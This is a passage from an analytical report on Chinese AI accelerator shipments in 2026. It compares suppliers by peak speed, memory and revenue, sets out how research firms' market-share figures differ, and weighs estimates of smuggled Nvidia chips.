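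This check is only rough, because the ministry may measure speed using numbers with fewer bits, some accelerators were probably not yet installed at the end of June, and owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to report them. Still, the other suppliers' share of new computing power was more likely between 20% and 30% than near either end of the full range.

### Why peak speed also misleads

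Peak speed can be a poor guide to a chip's usefulness. The H20's peak speed is less than half the A800's, but industry insiders cited by 环球网 in January said that the 810E beat the A800 overall and matched the H20, which implies that the H20 is also better than the A800 overall. The H20 makes up for its low speed with more memory and faster links to other chips.

Memory speed matters most when a model writes its answer. Huawei's two 950 chips have the same compute die, but the 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes per second from memory and the 950DT reads 4. If a chip must read 100 gigabytes for each token, the 950PR can produce at most 16 tokens per second for a single request, and the 950DT can produce at most 40. The 950PR suits an earlier stage of inference, when the chip processes the user's whole request at once and calculation speed matters more.

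The amount of memory on each chip matters too. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 1,340 gigabytes in 16-bit form, or all the memory of 14 T-Head 810Es. Each conversation needs more memory to store what came before. Alibaba Cloud warns in its *SDK release notes* that a single 810E server may therefore handle fewer requests at a time with the 16-bit version, and recommends an 8-bit version instead.

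T-Head does better when the comparison is by memory instead of speed. It shipped 33% to 48% more units than Cambricon in the first half, and those units had 60% to 77% more memory in total.

Faster links also help with jobs that need several chips. The 810E exchanges data at 700 gigabytes per second, compared with 400 for the A800.

The comparison also depends on how many bits the chips use for each number. According to EvoKernel, Huawei's 950DT server is 3.7 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, while Hygon's K100 does not support 4-bit calculation. A comparison at 4 bits would therefore favor the newest chips.

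Software can matter more than any of these hardware differences. TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance* describes a test in which Alibaba's model Qwen3.7-Max spent about 35 hours rewriting the software for an inference job on the M890. The new version ran ten times as fast as the reference version, although the chip's peak speed had not changed. A gain that large suggests that the reference version was poorly optimized.

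Moving programs from Nvidia's chips also takes some work. Alibaba Cloud's programming guide, *PPU编程指南 (v1.4)*, calls the 810E's software "fully compatible" with CUDA but warns that programs already compiled for Nvidia's chips won't run. Customers need the source code to recompile them, which is a problem if they bought the software from someone else.

Some researchers are starting to measure chips by more than peak speed. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index for inference that also includes memory and links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Most of the smaller Chinese suppliers have no such index, so peak speed remains the only practical way to weight their units.

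### Revenue per accelerator

Revenue offers another way to weight the units, since customers presumably pay more for accelerators that are more useful to them. Only three of the smaller suppliers have both a reported revenue for the first half of 2026 and a unit count from IDC:

| Supplier | Revenue (billion yuan) | Units | Revenue per unit (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon (data-center products) | 5.994 | 90,000 to 100,000 | 60,000 to 67,000 |
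| Moore Threads (all products) | 1.736 | 50,000 to 70,000 | 25,000 to 35,000 |
| Hygon (including server processors) | 9.1 | 50,000 to 70,000 | 130,000 to 182,000 |

Only Cambricon's figure comes close to a price, because the other two companies' revenue includes other products.

The best check on Cambricon's figure is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. Cambricon reported selling 117,436 units that year. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,200 cheap chips for small devices, which left about 110,000 Siyuan 590s at an average of 58,760 yuan each. That is 5% fewer than the 116,000 accelerators IDC counted. At the same price, Cambricon's revenue for the first half of 2026 would represent sales of about 102,000 accelerators, just above the top of IDC's range.

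Prices can change quickly, though. Epoch AI's estimate of Cambricon's average price in 2024 is 46,560 yuan, which implies a 26% rise by 2025. Epoch AI suggests that ByteDance got a steep discount in 2024, when it was almost the only buyer of an unproven chip. Dividing the 2025 revenue by the 2024 price would have overstated Cambricon's shipments by about a quarter.

Sales of complete servers also distort the calculation. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone. A supplier that switched from cards to servers could therefore report over a third more revenue without shipping any more accelerators. Companies also often record revenue when a customer accepts a delivery, which may happen in a later half-year than IDC's count of the units.

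Prices suggest that Nvidia's buyers were paying for software, memory and faster links as well as peak speed. Epoch AI puts the H20's price in 2025 at $10,000 to $13,000, or about 67,000 to 87,000 yuan. Cambricon earned about as much per accelerator as the low end of that range, although the Siyuan 590's rated peak speed is nearly twice the H20's.

### Training and inference

These suppliers' chips are more competitive in inference than in training the largest models. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*, Chinese companies are catching up in inference, but China had to withdraw demands that companies train on domestic chips, because those chips were no clear alternative to Nvidia's.

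In 2025, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, because the software for Chinese chips was unstable, buggy and poorly documented. The software has improved since then, but according to Li, Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models in July 2026.

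The most direct evidence of large-scale training on one of these suppliers' chips comes from Alibaba. In January, 环球网 reported that Alibaba used Zhenwu chips on a large scale to train and run its Qwen models, and that its cloud had several clusters of 10,000 or more Zhenwu chips. The article doesn't name a specific model or give the share of training done on Zhenwu, so the training could range from building a flagship model to adjusting finished ones. For Cambricon, the only evidence is the company's own statement that some internet customers have begun to train on its chips at scale.

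Developers' own documents don't reliably show which chips they train on either. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found signs of Nvidia hardware in 1,581 of 3,876 cases. Zhipu AI was the only notable lab whose training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend, and at least 40% of top models had no hardware information. DeepSeek has reportedly trained on Ascend without mentioning it in its technical reports. Other labs could be training on Zhenwu or Cambricon chips without mentioning it.

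The suppliers' first-half shipments had a combined peak speed equal to about 190,000 H100s, less than a third of what the American lab xAI had at the end of 2025, and this limits how much training the chips could support. The chips also come in about ten designs and are spread over hundreds of customers, which makes it harder to gather enough matching chips for a large training run.

### How other research firms measure the market

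Other research firms report very different shares, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | Accelerators shipped to data centers, first half of 2026 | Chinese suppliers at 58% to 66% |
| TrendForce | AI servers, forecast for 2026 | Chinese suppliers at 79% |
| TrendForce | High-end AI chips, forecast for 2026 | Chinese suppliers at nearly 90% |
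| Morgan Stanley | Self-sufficiency in AI chips, forecast for 2026 | 45% |
| Bernstein | Nvidia's market share, forecast for 2026 | 8% |
| Epoch AI | Computing power of leading chips | Covers only Huawei and Cambricon among Chinese suppliers |

Deng reports that TrendForce's forecast for servers splits the Chinese share into 56% for chip companies, led by Huawei and Cambricon, and 23% for chips that internet companies design themselves. In IDC's data, the closest equivalent to the second group is T-Head and Kunlunxin, with 11%.

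One possible reason is that TrendForce leaves out Nvidia cards that reached China unofficially. That wouldn't explain why internet companies' chips account for 29% of the Chinese total in TrendForce's forecast, when T-Head and Kunlunxin had only 16% to 18% of Chinese suppliers' units in IDC's count. TrendForce may include chips from companies such as Tencent, or it may count servers instead of accelerators, so that a server with 16 accelerators counts the same as one with eight.

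IDC and TrendForce already had different figures for 2025. TrendForce put foreign suppliers' share of AI servers at 34% that year, while IDC put Nvidia and AMD's share of accelerators at 59%. Comparing IDC's 2026 figures with TrendForce's 2025 figures would suggest that foreign suppliers had barely lost any share, but each firm's own data show a larger loss.

Morgan Stanley's 45% is well below IDC's figure for Chinese suppliers. It is close to the speed-weighted share if all of Nvidia's units are H200s, so the bank may be measuring computing power or spending. The bank's method is unknown, so the match could also be a coincidence.

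Bernstein's figure for Nvidia is probably low because Bernstein left out most of Nvidia's unofficial sales, not because it counted more Chinese chips. Its estimate for Huawei in 2025 was 700,000 units, compared with IDC's 812,000. IDC's count for Huawei is not unusually high, since the research firm SemiAnalysis arrived at 805,000, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's database leaves out T-Head, Kunlunxin, Hygon and the younger Chinese firms, which together accounted for about 720,000 of the units IDC counted in 2025, roughly 18% of the Chinese market. The omission hardly affects a global estimate. At the average speed in the example above, those units equal about 180,000 H100s, less than 2% of the more than 10 million that the companies in the database sold that year.

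### Chips that are hard to count

Smuggled chips are the largest known gap in the data. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought Nvidia chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, and gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled into China. It added up the shipments alleged in court cases and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100s, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each probably sold, which gave a median of about 700,000. Their rough agreement is reassuring, though both estimates rely partly on the same news reports.

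Chips smuggled into China probably added more computing power in 2025 than all the Chinese suppliers other than Huawei did. Those suppliers shipped about 838,000 accelerators, equal to about 210,000 H100s at the average speed in the example. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips that year is more than twice that, though the low end of its range, 189,000 H100 equivalents, is slightly lower.

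Nobody outside IDC knows how many of these chips are in its count. The effect on the other suppliers' 38% depends on what IDC included:

- If IDC missed 140,000 smuggled chips, half of Epoch AI's median for 2025, the share would be 35%.
- If it missed 375,000, half of the top of Epoch AI's range for that year, the share would be 32%.
- If IDC counted only Nvidia's official shipments and these were zero, as Tom's Hardware reported, the share would be 57%. But IDC clearly counted something more.

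Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, has said that Nvidia's share in China is hard to measure. The uncertainty about smuggling supports him, since the top of Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled in 2025 is almost seven times the bottom. Xu has also said that Huawei has probably overtaken Nvidia. Even if IDC's unit counts are right, that could be true in computing power if most of Nvidia's units were slow chips.

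Customs data also point to unofficial imports. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, but countries' trade records often differ for other reasons.

Neither IDC's count nor Epoch AI's smuggling estimate includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, because the chips never enter China. US rules generally permit these rentals, but it can be hard to tell them apart from smuggling. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, in storage or somewhere else.

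Renting chips abroad can also make China look less dependent on Nvidia than it is. A company that trains a model on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia and then runs it on Cambricon chips in China would appear in IDC's data only as a buyer of Chinese accelerators.
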